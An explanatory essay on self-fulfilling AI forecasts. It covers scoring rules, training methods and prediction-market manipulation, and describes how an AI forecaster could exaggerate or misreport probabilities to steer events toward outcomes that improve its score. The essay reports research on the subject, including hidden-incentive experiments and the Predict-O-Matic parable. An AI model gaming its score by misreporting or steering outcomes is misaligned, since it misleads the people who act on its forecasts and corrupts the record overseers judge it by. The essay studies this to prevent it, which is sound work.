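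Forecasts of 10% and 90% get the same Brier score, but a forecaster that can misreport scores better at the upper end. With the same response function, the best report near the lower end is about 3%, which leads to an 8% chance of a run and a score of 0.078. At the upper end, the best report is 100%, which leads to a 94.6% chance of a run and a score of 0.054. Lower Brier scores are better, so a forecaster that optimised its score would announce that a run was certain.

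The exponential rule nearly eliminates the misreporting but makes the choice of fixed point worse. A correct forecast scores better the more likely the event is, so the forecaster would always choose the fixed point near 90%. Reversing the formula to favour the lowest fixed point would help the bank, but someone would have to decide for every question which outcome was bad. The score would then partly reward the forecaster for producing the other outcome.

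A forecast with a small calibration error can also have a very large effect on the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a case in which the public follows the forecast almost completely. The event's true probability is 2.4% plus 0.97 times the forecast, capped at 80%. The only fixed point is 80%, which gives a Brier score of 0.16. If the forecaster publishes 0% instead, the true probability falls to 2.4% and the score improves to 0.024. This forecast is wrong by only 2.4 points, but it lowers the chance of the event by nearly 78 points compared with the honest forecast.

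Since the incentive to steer comes from the unpredictability part of the score, Boeken and colleagues propose scoring only the error. They estimate it from n cases with the same published forecast p, in which the event happened in a share s of cases:

(s − p)² − s(1 − s)/(n − 1).

The subtraction corrects for chance differences between the share and the true probability. If a forecaster publishes 85% for 100 cases and the event happens in 75 of them, the estimate is 0.010 − 0.0019 = 0.0081. An honest forecaster scores zero on average, and a dishonest one scores worse. All fixed points get the same score, so the forecaster no longer has a reason to prefer a 90% chance of a bank run to a 10% chance, but it also has no reason to prefer the 10%.

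The method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions, and a national election has only one. An examiner could group different events that received the same forecast, but this would remove the reward for telling them apart. Someone who forecast a 30% chance of rain for all ten occasions in Brier's example, three of which had rain, would then do as well as a forecaster who knew exactly which occasions would have rain.

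## Would an AI trained for accuracy learn to steer, and can training prevent it?

Training on a score that rewards steering might not produce a forecaster that steers. Two training procedures can use the same score but lead to different forecasts, because each compares a different set of outcomes.

In the biased coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance of heads is 70% before anyone publishes a forecast. Publishing a forecast p changes that chance to f(p) = 0.6 + 0.2p. A forecaster for this coin ends up predicting 70%, 75% or 83%, depending on how developers train it.

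### Fitting to outcomes that are already fixed

Suppose the developers train the system only on old tosses, from before anyone published a forecast. Heads came up 70% of the time, so the system learns to forecast 70%. Its forecasts can't change tosses that have already happened, so exaggerating only makes its score worse.

This doesn't settle what the system will do after release, when people start reacting to its forecasts. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that many policies would do equally well on historical data. One system may have learnt to report the probability it calculates, and another to report whatever will get the best expected score. They give the same answers on old questions. But if either 80% or 30% would be correct once published, the second system picks 80% because publishing it makes the outcome more predictable, while the first has no reason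 to prefer either.

A system might have learnt to maximise its total accuracy over all the questions it will ever answer, so it would benefit from being asked many easy ones. Or it might try to make its earlier forecasts come true if it later got the chance. Training on old data can't rule out either policy, because the system has no opportunity to influence past questions or outcomes.

Rubi and Johannes think honest reporting may be the more likely result because it is simpler. Both policies require the system to calculate a probability, but maximising the score requires a further calculation that brings no benefit in training. This seems a reasonable guess, though they have no experiment to support it.

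### Retraining on outcomes that the forecasts influenced

Suppose the developers release the system that forecasts 70%, collect the new tosses and retrain. Heads now comes up 74% of the time, so the next version forecasts 74%. Later versions forecast 74.8% and 74.96%, and the forecasts settle at the fixed point of 75%. Each round finds the best forecast for tosses that have already happened. No round compares the tosses that follow a forecast of 75% with those that would follow 83%, so retraining doesn't reveal that the exaggerated forecast would score better.

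The convergence theorem has three conditions, which Kehrenberg and colleagues restate:

- The loss is strongly convex, meaning that its curve bends upwards everywhere by at least some amount γ.
- The slope of the loss changes by at most β for each unit of change in the model or the data.
- The sensitivity of the outcomes to the model is below γ/β. Sensitivity is how far the distribution of outcomes moves for each unit of change in the model.

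For a single probability under the Brier score, γ and β are both 2 and the sensitivity is the forecast's influence, so the limit on that influence is 1. The theorem guarantees nothing if any of its conditions fails. A neural network's loss is generally not convex in its parameters, so for a language model the theorem is at best a guide.

Developers can also adjust the forecast slightly after each outcome instead of refitting it completely. Treutlein and Hudson show in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that such small steps converge to a nearby fixed point whenever the slope of the response function there is below 1, even if steeply negative. In the distancing example with less rigid officials, full revision ended up alternating between 100% and 0%, but a forecaster that moves only a tenth of the way toward the fully revised forecast each time goes from 49% to 49.6%, 49.84%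 and 49.94%, and settles at 50%.

Retraining can reach a bad fixed point, such as the 90% chance of a bank run in Oesterheld and colleagues' example, even though it doesn't select fixed points by their score.

Retraining can also push people to an extreme without any aim to. For example, an app might predict every morning whether its user will have coffee or tea, naming each drink as often as he has chosen it in the past. He always has coffee when the app predicts coffee, but he has tea only 99% of the time when it predicts tea. If the app starts by predicting each drink half the time, it predicts coffee 75% of the time after 69 rounds of retraining. Eventually he drinks only coffee, even though he began with almost no preference.

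### Optimising through the forecast's effect

The system ends up at 83% if training takes account of how the forecast changes the outcome. The difference comes down to one term. When the developers use an outcome that has already arrived, as a 0 or a 1, the average adjustment to the forecast is proportional to

2(f(p) − p),

which is zero at a fixed point. The adjustment that actually improves the expected Brier score is proportional to

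2(f(p) − p) + a(2p − 1),

where a is the influence. The extra term is the gain from making the event more predictable. At 75% the first part is zero but the extra term is 0.1, so the forecast keeps rising until the two parts cancel at 83%.

Programmers can remove the extra term with a "stop-gradient", an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating how to adjust the system. Training on sampled outcomes has the same effect automatically, because the calculation doesn't include the forecast's influence on the outcome.

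Reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, can bring the extra term back. Treutlein and Hudson discuss two such methods. A policy-gradient method tries different forecasts and makes those that scored well more likely. Q-learning estimates a score for each possible forecast and picks the best. If each forecast in training produces its own outcome, both methods favour 83% because forecasts of 83% scored better, and the system doesn't need to understand why they did.

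### Experiments with hidden incentives

A seemingly unrelated change to a system's training can also lead it to steer. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive "hidden" if some behaviour would improve a system's score but the system's training would not produce it. They asked whether a different training method would reveal the incentive.

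In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that each average zero, and its loss is the squared error. The intended answer is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. The false prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round but makes the next round easier.

The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. The researchers set the learner to count only the current reward, so it should always defect. Cooperating counts as a failure because it means the learner is giving up reward now to improve its future situation.

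Learners trained normally almost never failed either test. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed under this procedure, even though the researchers had not changed the loss or the rewards. Learners that had given up some performance in earlier rounds had easier rounds by the time of selection, so the procedure copied them.

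Systems sometimes failed without this kind of selection. In three of five runs, a plain Q-learning system that was supposed to ignore the future cooperated 80–90% of the time. This is probably because a learner that cooperates in one round is likely to have cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperation tends to coincide with good rewards, and the system attributes those rewards to cooperating.

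Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service, where seeing an article increases users' interest in its topic and users who dislike the articles drift away. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. The simulated audience typically ended up with a single type of user. Among equally accurate recommenders, the extra shift appeared only above 60% accuracy, so weaker recommenders apparently couldn't exploit the incentive.

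The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits another. It reduced failures in the two simple tests to nearly the ordinary level, although in one setting with ten learners, they still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation.

The researchers designed these environments so that steering was possible, and the learners were tiny compared with a language model. The results therefore show that a training method can reveal an incentive to steer, but not how often this happens in practice.

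A company could create similar selection by accident. Suppose it releases coin forecasters that give probabilities of 70%, 75% and 83% to separate groups of users, and keeps the one with the best record. On average, the 83% version does best, even if nobody trained any of them to steer. But its expected score is only 0.004 better than the 75% version's, so the gap would reach twice its standard error only after about 29,000 tosses per version. A lender or a news service might have that much data, but a forecaster of national elections never will.

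### The Predict-O-Matic

People who work on AI safety often discuss this problem through *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the researcher Abram Demski. In the story, a company is building a machine that will answer everyone's questions about the future. An intern objects that its answers will shape events, and that several answers might each come true if the machine gave them. If the machine works to reduce its long-run prediction error, it may favour whichever of these answers makes the world easier to predict.

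One proposed safeguard is a machine with no concept of itself. It would treat its own forecasts as having no effect on the world, so it would see only one correct answer to each question. But such a machine might still make self-fulfilling forecasts by imitating a predictor that it knows to be reliable. For the bank with three fixed points, this could happen as follows:

1. The machine has learnt that a certain AI's published forecasts nearly always come true. It is in fact that AI, but doesn't know this.
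2. Someone asks it for the chance of a bank run. It expects the reliable AI to publish a forecast that depositors will read.
3. It tries the guess that this forecast will be 50%. Depositors' reactions would then make the chance 47.6%, so the reliable AI would be wrong, which seems implausible.
4. It changes the guess to 47.6% and works out the reaction again. It continues until the forecast and the outcome agree, at 10%.
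5. It answers 10%.

This is the same series of revisions as in retraining, but within a single calculation. Starting from a guess of 70%, the machine would answer 90%. Its beliefs about the reliable AI can also be self-confirming. If it has learnt that this AI usually gives the most pessimistic answer that will come true, it will answer 90%, adding another example of the pattern.

The argument shows only that steering is possible. It requires a machine that keeps revising its forecast to account for the forecast's effects until the two match, and a different method of prediction might never do this. Rubi and Johannes suggest breaking the loop by having the machine assume that the published forecast comes from some simpler forecaster. If the simpler forecaster always predicts 50%, the machine predicts 47.6% and stops. This leaves a small error, because publishing 47.6% makes the true chance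 44.6%.

Another reply is that developers can avoid the problem by choosing carefully which results count towards training (credit assignment). If they train only on forecasts that nobody saw before the outcome was known, influence can't improve a training score. Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" is based on this idea. The usual answer is that a very capable system could work out from general knowledge that self-fulfilling forecasts exist, even if it had never made one.

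A system that knows about self-fulfilling forecasts has a reason to make them only if training has also given it a goal like "get a good score" rather than a habit like "report the probability". If both would produce the same forecasts on the available data, developers can't use that data to tell which one the system has learned. Careful credit assignment is still worth doing because it removes the reward for steering, but it can't guarantee that the system won't steer.

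### How language models learn to forecast

The usual way of training language models to forecast is closest to fitting to fixed outcomes. Developers start with a model trained to predict the next word in existing text. They collect questions that have already resolved, often from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and give the model news articles from before the answer was known. The model reasons about each question and states a probability. Developers then train it further on the reasoning that led to good forecasts, or use reinforcement learning with a reward such as the Brier score.

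The outcomes are already settled, so the model's forecasts can't affect them, and even reinforcement learning can't reward the model for doing so. The model may still learn a lot about how people react to forecasts, because its training text includes accounts of bank runs, polls and market panics.

The situation changes if developers train on questions that resolve after the model has published its forecasts. Periodic retraining on such questions would tend to lead towards fixed points. Reinforcement learning might go further and reward steering, but this depends on a technical detail. Some common methods draw several answers to the same question and reward each one for beating the group's average. Consider again an event with a fixed point of 70% and an influence of 0.3, and two draft forecasts of 70% and 85%:

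| How the developers score the drafts | Expected Brier score of 70% | Expected Brier score of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Both on the outcome after publishing 70% | 0.210 | 0.233 |
| Both on the outcome after publishing 85% | 0.192 | 0.201 |
| Each on the outcome after its own publication | 0.210 | 0.201 |

Lower scores are better, so the exaggerated draft wins only in the last row. When the drafts share an outcome, they also share any benefit from making it predictable, so comparing them mostly rewards accuracy. A developer who wants to train on live questions can remove much of the incentive to steer by scoring several drafts on each outcome. This wouldn't help if the developer then chose between finished models by their separate public records.

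There seems to be no direct evidence that a deployed AI forecaster steers events to improve its score. The experiments by Krueger and colleagues used artificial environments, and the Predict-O-Matic is a thought experiment. An ordinary accuracy record wouldn't show whether a forecaster is steering. A better test would randomly vary which forecasts people see, to measure how the forecasts affect outcomes, and then check whether the model's forecasts move away from its best estimates in the direction that makes outcomes more predictable. That would also require a way to find out its best estimates.

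### Reporting a set of probabilities

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) accepts that forecasts influence people and tries to remove the AI's choice between possible forecasts. His example is a founder who asks an AI how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will see the answer too. Forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each be correct once announced, so the AI would be making a decision about her company by picking one. Heitzig proposes that the AI instead report a set of probabilities, using a rule fixed in advance.

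Let C be the reported set and f(C) the probability of success once the AI has announced it. A reader might narrow C down to some smaller set C′ and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires

C = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

The set C must contain exactly the probabilities that result from narrowing the answer to each of its subsets. One subset is the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, so C always contains the chance of success without a forecast.

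Several sets may meet this requirement, and the AI must report the smallest. A smallest set always exists because enlarging C keeps all its old subsets and adds new ones, so the right-hand side of the equation can only grow. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, any operation on sets with this property has a least fixed point, which is the smallest set that it leaves unchanged. People's reactions don't have to be continuous or go in any particular direction. If nobody reacts to the forecast, the set contains only the ordinary probability.

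However, the smallest set can have an awkward shape. Suppose the start-up has a 40% chance of success without a forecast, and that a vague answer unsettles the founder and pulls the chance back towards 40%. The smallest set then contains everything from 10% to about 26%, plus scattered points up to 40%. Heitzig therefore also considers requiring the AI to report an interval.

Under three assumptions, the interval runs from the probability without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated revision from there would reach. For the start-up, that is 10% to 40%. The assumptions are that a higher single forecast never lowers the true probability (monotonicity), that the true probability responds continuously to the forecast, and that announcing a range does not produce a more extreme reaction than announcing the single values within it.

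The monotonicity assumption excludes self-defeating forecasts, such as those for the country road, where f(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. If the chance of a jam there is 20% without a forecast and the other two assumptions hold, an interval answer still exists, but it runs from 20% to 74%, which is too wide to help a driver much.

The start-up's interval also leaves out 80% and 90%, which would have been correct and much better for the founder. Heitzig offers a variant that includes every single-number forecast that would be correct, but the resulting interval is 10% to 90%, which gives her very little information. People still have to choose between these rules, but they can do so openly and before anyone asks a question.

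Heitzig presents the proposal as a possible part of the "Scientist AI" programme at LawZero, a research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) describes the programme's aim as a highly intelligent system whose understanding of the world is separate from any preference about how events unfold. The design has a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a Scaffold, which decides what to release. The Scaffold may have to choose between several forecasts that would each be correct, and Heitzig's rule would make that choice automatic. The rule doesn't fit the design perfectly, because it produces a set and the Scaffold releases a single output.

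With this division, a network would estimate the probability of the event after each possible report, and a separate search would use these estimates to find the smallest set. Developers would score the network only on the accuracy of its estimates, so training would not adjust it according to which answer the search found. But each event gives an outcome only for the report that people received. The search also relies on the network's estimates for all the other reports, and Heitzig leaves open how to train those. An error in those estimates could change the published answer without affecting the network's score.

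One of the programme's criteria for the Scaffold is to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm. Heitzig's rule omits this preference by design. If a bank could end up with either a 10% or a 90% chance of a run, many people would probably prefer a rule that favours the bank's survival, provided they had chosen the rule themselves.

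## How far can today's AI forecasting records be trusted as their influence grows?

AI forecasters have built most of their track records on questions where hardly anyone was likely to act on their answers, so their accuracy probably reflects real foresight. It is less clear that the same systems will stay accurate, or useful, once traders and governments act on their forecasts.

### The latest results

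In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest that hundreds of people and bots enter, for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AIs also took second and fifth place. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. The entrants whose forecasts were closest to the truth for longest scored the most points. Jeffrey Liang spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars building the winning bot. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

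A single forecasting cup is weak evidence because it has only about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI from the startup Preseen came third in the spring cup, but that Preseen's Chestnut bot had fallen to about 40th partway through the summer cup. The entrants also aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. A forecaster who works with Preseen writes in the newsletter Telling the Future (2026) that the cups are "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions".

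ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with "superforecasters", people who have done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best system, from the company Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, so there was little evidence that either was more accurate.

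But the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to adjust for how hard the two sets of questions were. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing AI systems that keep improving with a single old set of human forecasts. (Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer.)

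Metaculus avoids this problem in FutureEval, a series of tournaments in which bots and ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions in the same season. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 questions in common, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. A team of the ten best bots scored −1.25 against the professionals, where zero means equal accuracy. A year earlier, the bots had scored −20.03. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they scored −0.26 in the summer round, and that neither 2026 gap was statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

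The best bots and the best people are therefore about equally accurate on questions that resolve within months.

### What a bot adds to the market price

Half the questions on ForecastBench come from prediction markets and similar sites, and entrants can see the site's current probability in the question, so a bot could do fairly well by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, calculates that copying would earn 70.9 points on the benchmark's index, on which always saying 50% earns 50. The superforecasters have 75.6 points and Cassi 76.6. The benchmark's own baseline models typically score 68.1 when they see the site's probability, which is worse than copying it, and 51.5 when they don't.

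Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and both beat the price when tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out before the analysis.

Copying market prices matters because a price is a published forecast and can affect the outcome it predicts. Suppose a high price for "this bank will fail" frightens depositors and the bank fails. A bot that copied the price gets an excellent score, although it neither foresaw the failure nor caused it. Subtracting the price's Brier score from the bot's removes this unearned credit. ForecastBench does this when scoring market questions, but its published index doesn't show what score a bot would get by copying prices.

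### Who could have acted on the forecasts?

A forecast can affect an event only if it reaches someone who can influence that event. Metaculus shows visitors a Community Prediction that combines many people's forecasts, but a single entrant has little effect on that number, and oil traders have far more prominent sources of information. A state legislature is also unlikely to change its policy on data centres because of a bot's forecast in a contest with a $5,000 prize.

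ForecastBench forecasts are also unlikely to affect the outcomes they predict. Each round has 500 questions, half of them about data series such as share prices and Wikipedia statistics. Even someone who saw a model's 62% forecast on one of these questions would rarely have both the means and a reason to change the outcome.

Metaculus requires bots in FutureEval to post a comment explaining each forecast. The spring questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026 and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public by mid-March. Both companies could affect those outcomes, but there is no sign that they consulted the bots. Many of the bots have no audience outside the tournament. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten, according to Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*.

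An AI system may be able to affect the outcome of a forecasting question about AI systems. Metaculus once asked whether one of its bots would reach the top 100 of its cup for early 2025. Metaculus records that the bots in the tournament gave this an 81% chance and the professionals 0.7%, and it happened. Any bot that was in both contests could have helped make its forecast true by forecasting well in the cup. That influence would be harmless, and nothing suggests that it explains the bots' success.

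Trading records are different because a trade immediately changes the price that everyone in the market sees. Theo Summer, a cofounder of the startup Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet real money. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, so it is an extreme result from a large number of traders. FutureSearch, another startup, had a more ordinary gain of 6% since June on an initial $100,000.

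Profit is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a Brier score. A trader might buy a contract at 40 cents, watch others follow until the price reaches 50 cents, and sell at a 25% profit before anyone knows the outcome. Traders also choose their markets, so they can skip any question on which they have no edge. Large trades also correct the mispricing that made them profitable. When Astral Codex Ten asked the founder with the $35 whether he could do it again, he said he couldn't because his AI had already taken the easy money on Kalshi.

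Some AI forecasts are now public before the outcome is decided. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists probabilities from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch alongside those of experts, and includes the AI systems' reasons. Telling the Future invites its readers to look up Preseen's forecast for the 2026 Senate race in Michigan, which voters can read before they vote. Their reaction is probably negligible so far, given that turnout changed little even after nationally reported polls in Switzerland.

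### Tests on past events

A forecaster cannot influence the outcomes of past events, whether it is being tested or trained on them. The Hindustan Times points out that developers can also wipe a bot's memory, change its instructions and run the same question again, which nobody can do with a person.

When an AI forecaster is tested on past events, the answer may leak into the test. A language model may have read about the outcome in its training text. A search tool may return an article that somebody updated later without changing its date. The choice of questions can also give the answer away, because a list drawn from old news will contain more banks that failed than banks that had an uneventful year.

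Small leaks matter because the differences between good forecasters are small. Suppose a model would have an average Brier score of 0.20 without leaks, but leaks reveal the answers to one question in ten and it scores zero on those. Its average improves to 0.18. That gain of 0.02 is larger than the superforecasters' advantage over the market price on ForecastBench, which Dominus puts at about 0.017. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes tests on past events as useful but error-prone, and doesn't treat them as conclusive evidence that bots have caught up with superforecasters.

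Metaculus (2026) and the Forecasting Research Institute use open questions for this reason, since nobody can leak an answer that doesn't exist yet. But open questions are also the only ones that a forecast can influence. This was a good trade while AI forecasts had few readers, and it becomes a worse one as the readership grows. (Even a test on past events is only free of the tested model's own influence. The polls and prices of the time may already have changed what happened.)

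### Who uses AI forecasts now

Veniamin Veselovsky, Preseen's other cofounder, told the Hürriyet Daily News that hedge funds were usually the quickest to buy. Toby Shevlane, a cofounder of Mantic, said "it's probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because some Mantic customers use its forecasts when they trade. This is a guess from someone who sells the product, and there seem to be no published measurements of the effect. But it is plausible, because a fund that trades on a forecast moves the price at least slightly.

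Mantic also gives a large American company likely scenarios for regulation in its industry, and has worked for the British government. Such customers may matter even if they are few, because a company that expects a new rule can lobby against it, and a government can sometimes decide whether the forecast event happens.

Lower prices will probably bring AI forecasts more users. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes about ten minutes. When Astral Codex Ten asked two AI systems whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, FutureSearch's gave a 7% chance and Preseen's gave 8.8%. Many of these products use the same underlying language models and read the same news, so they may share mistakes, and similar answers are less reassuring than they would be from independent systems.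 Two companies that buy forecasts from different suppliers could then react in the same way to what is effectively one forecast.

### When the audience grows

A forecasting record built before anyone saw the forecasts can quickly become misleading. Suppose the country road in the earlier example jams 90% of the time when drivers get no forecast, and a navigation system that has learnt this always publishes a 90% chance of a jam. If a share s of drivers see the forecast p and react as before, the true chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8sp.

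| Share of drivers who see the forecast | True chance of a jam | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.09 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.15 |
| 50% | 54% | 0.38 |
| All | 18% | 0.67 |

The system hasn't changed, and its information about the road is as good as before. The problem also takes a while to show up in its average score. If it made 900 forecasts that no driver saw and then 100 that every driver saw, its overall score is 0.15, still much better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Someone choosing a navigation system by its full record would pick one whose current forecasts are worse than always saying 50%.

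People who keep checking the forecasts would at least notice this failure and stop listening, but they would miss self-fulfilling errors because those forecasts come true. Today's contests also cover the period in which people have the least time to react. The cup's forecasts extend about four months ahead, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists long-term accuracy as an open problem.

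### A game in which accuracy earns trust

Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*, model what happens when people trust a forecaster according to its past accuracy. Their players face a collective risk, such as an epidemic that only enough vaccinated people can prevent. Each player has an endowment B and decides whether to cooperate, which costs a fraction c of it. A group of M players needs K cooperators, where K is a fixed fraction of M, rounded up. With k cooperators, the expected payoffs are:

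- for a player who doesn't cooperate, B if k is at least K, and (1 − r)B if it isn't, where r is the risk of losing everything;
- for a player who cooperates, the same amount minus cB.

Suppose ten players have $100 each and cooperating costs $20. The group succeeds if at least five cooperate, and failure brings a 40% risk of losing the $100. A player gains from cooperating only if exactly four of the other nine do, because she then spends $20 to remove an expected loss of $40. If fewer than four others cooperate, her money is wasted, and if more than four do, the group is safe without her. There are therefore two kinds of stable outcome: nobody cooperates and the group expects to keep $600 in total, or exactly five cooperate and it keeps $900.

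A forecaster now announces who will cooperate. To begin with, the players trust it completely. After each round, it retrains and predicts that the players will repeat what they just did. The outcome then depends on how many cooperators it names in its first forecast.

| Cooperators in the first forecast | Cooperators in round 1 | Cooperators in round 2 and later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
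| Any other number | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the four players who were expected to cooperate see only three others on the list and give up. The remaining six each see four and cooperate. The forecaster then announces six cooperators, so every player concludes that the group doesn't need her.

Once nobody cooperates, the forecaster predicts that nobody will and is right about every player in every round. It would be equally accurate if five cooperated, but nothing in retraining favors that outcome. Góis and colleagues prove that, with one group and a randomly chosen first forecast, retraining settles within two steps, and the probability of ending with no cooperators approaches 1 as the group grows. If the first forecast is equally likely to be any number of cooperators from zero to ten, ten of the eleven possible forecasts lead to no cooperation. With 100 players and a threshold of 50,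 100 of the 101 do.

This is what they mean by accuracy minimising welfare. The group could briefly do even worse, since four people cooperating in vain would leave it with an expected $520, but that outcome isn't stable. The result also depends on the forecaster being poorly informed at the start. If it knew the threshold, it could name exactly five people and be right from the first round.

Complete trust is unrealistic, so the full model lets each player weigh the forecast against her own expectations. Let τ be the probability she gives to the forecaster's being the better guide. After each round she updates it by Bayes' rule:

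new τ = τF / (τF + (1 − τ)S),

where F is the probability that the forecaster gave to what her neighbours did, and S is the probability that she would have given it herself. She cooperates if

τf + (1 − τ)s > c/r.

Here f and s are the chances, according to the forecaster and herself, that her own contribution would be the deciding one.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Three players have $100 each and need two cooperators. Cooperating costs $12 and the risk is again 40%, so c/r is 0.3. Each player thinks each of the others has an 80% chance of cooperating, so the chance that exactly one of them does is 32%. That is higher than c/r, so without a forecast all three cooperate and keep $88 each.

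Now a forecaster announces that each player has only a 10% chance of cooperating, which puts the chance of making the deciding contribution at 18%. The players half trust the forecaster, so they average its figure with their own and get 25%. Because this is below 30%, nobody cooperates, and each player expects $60 instead of $88. Yet F is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and S is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so their trust in the forecaster rises from 50% to 95%, which gives its forecasts even more influence in the next round.

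The players don't distinguish between foreseeing an outcome and helping to cause it when they decide which forecasts to trust. Their trust therefore limits the influence of forecasts that fail, but increases the influence of harmful ones that come true.

Góis and colleagues also describe a case where no accurate forecast leads to a good outcome. Three people stand in a line. Each person at the end shares a group only with the middle person, and that group succeeds only if both cooperate. The middle person's own group includes all three and needs two cooperators. All three must therefore cooperate for every group to succeed, but the middle person would then gain by not cooperating, because the two at the ends are enough for his own group. To make every group succeed, a forecaster has to mislead him, and he trusts it less afterwards. The best strategy lets trust fall and then rebuilds it. In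 some versions, the quickest way to rebuild trust is to bring about an outcome that the players find surprising and predict it correctly.

In simulations with networks of 20 players, forecasters trained for accuracy produced very little cooperation unless the threshold was low. Those trained for welfare produced more cooperation but were less accurate. The forecasters had access to the players' exact decision rule, which no real forecaster has, and no humans took part. Real people might also talk to each other or expect their neighbours to ignore the forecast. The simulations show that a forecaster can become both more trusted and more harmful without anyone intending it, but given these limits, they don't show how often accuracy and welfare conflict.

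### Better scores without a better forecast

A forecaster can influence its own record by publishing a forecast that changes the event. It can also choose which questions to answer and when to publish, change the event by other means, or affect how someone judges the outcome.

Metaculus ranks bots in its tournaments by total score, so a bot can't win by answering only a few questions that suit it. In the spring, FutureSearch's bot had an average score that would have put it in the top five, but it came 41st because it answered only 51 of the 297 questions. A company that advertises its own record can choose which questions to include. Shevlane says that the most advanced models can also write their own questions about the future. If such a system learns which kinds of question it scores well on, these may include some where it scores well because people follow its forecasts.

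Timing matters most for warnings. The agency described earlier, whose warnings prevented outbreaks and so ruined its score, would score better if it waited to warn until nobody could prevent the outbreak. The Metaculus Cup's rule weakens this incentive because it rewards accurate early forecasts.

Economists and computer scientists call it "outcome manipulation" when a forecaster changes the event being forecast. Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied it in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009). Suppose an engineer thinks her project has a 70% chance of finishing on time. If she forecasts 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.21, where lower is better. If she works slowly, she can cut the chance to 5%, honestly forecast 5%, and expect a score of 0.0475. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so she does best by reporting what she believes, but she can still improve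 her expected score by sabotaging the project.

Their remedy is a scoring rule that rewards a correct forecast more when the employer's preferred outcome is more likely, so sabotage lowers the forecaster's reward. The exponential rule described earlier has the same property and the same drawback, which is that someone has to decide in advance which outcome is better.

Bets create a simpler incentive to influence outcomes. Someone who holds 10,000 contracts that pay $1 each if an event happens gains $2,000 in expectation by raising its probability by 20 percentage points. The gain grows with the size of the bet, so a large trader may have reason to take an action that wouldn't be worth the trouble for a tournament prize.

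Traders can also push a price away from what they believe, perhaps to mislead others. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), Rasooly and Rozzi made random trades in 817 markets and recorded the prices every hour. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible 60 days later. Prices were harder to move in markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities. This could affect AI records too, since many ForecastBench entrants rely on market prices. A trader who moved the price in a market with little trading would distort the forecasts of every bot that copied it.

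People have already changed the outcomes of events traded on prediction markets. In October 2025, gamblers had bet on which words the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase would use on its quarterly call with investors. At the end of the call, its chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he had been following the bets and read out several of the words. He seems to have meant it as a joke, and the sums were small, but it took him only a few seconds to decide the outcome.

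Other cases concern how a bet is settled:

- In March 2025, Polymarket settled a bet on a minerals deal between Ukraine and the United States as "yes" although the two countries had not yet agreed one. Holders of a digital token vote on disputed bets there, and one large holder reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.
- In November 2025, someone at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, changed its online map of Ukraine to show a Russian advance shortly before Polymarket settled a bet by it. The institute later called the edit unauthorised.
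- In March 2026, Emanuel Fabian of the *Times of Israel* wrote that gamblers had threatened him to make him rewrite a report on an Iranian missile strike.
- In April 2026, the French weather service complained to the police about suspected tampering with a temperature sensor at a Paris airport. Polymarket used its readings to settle bets.

The sensor is a reminder that even a weather forecast is safe from influence only if the thermometer is.

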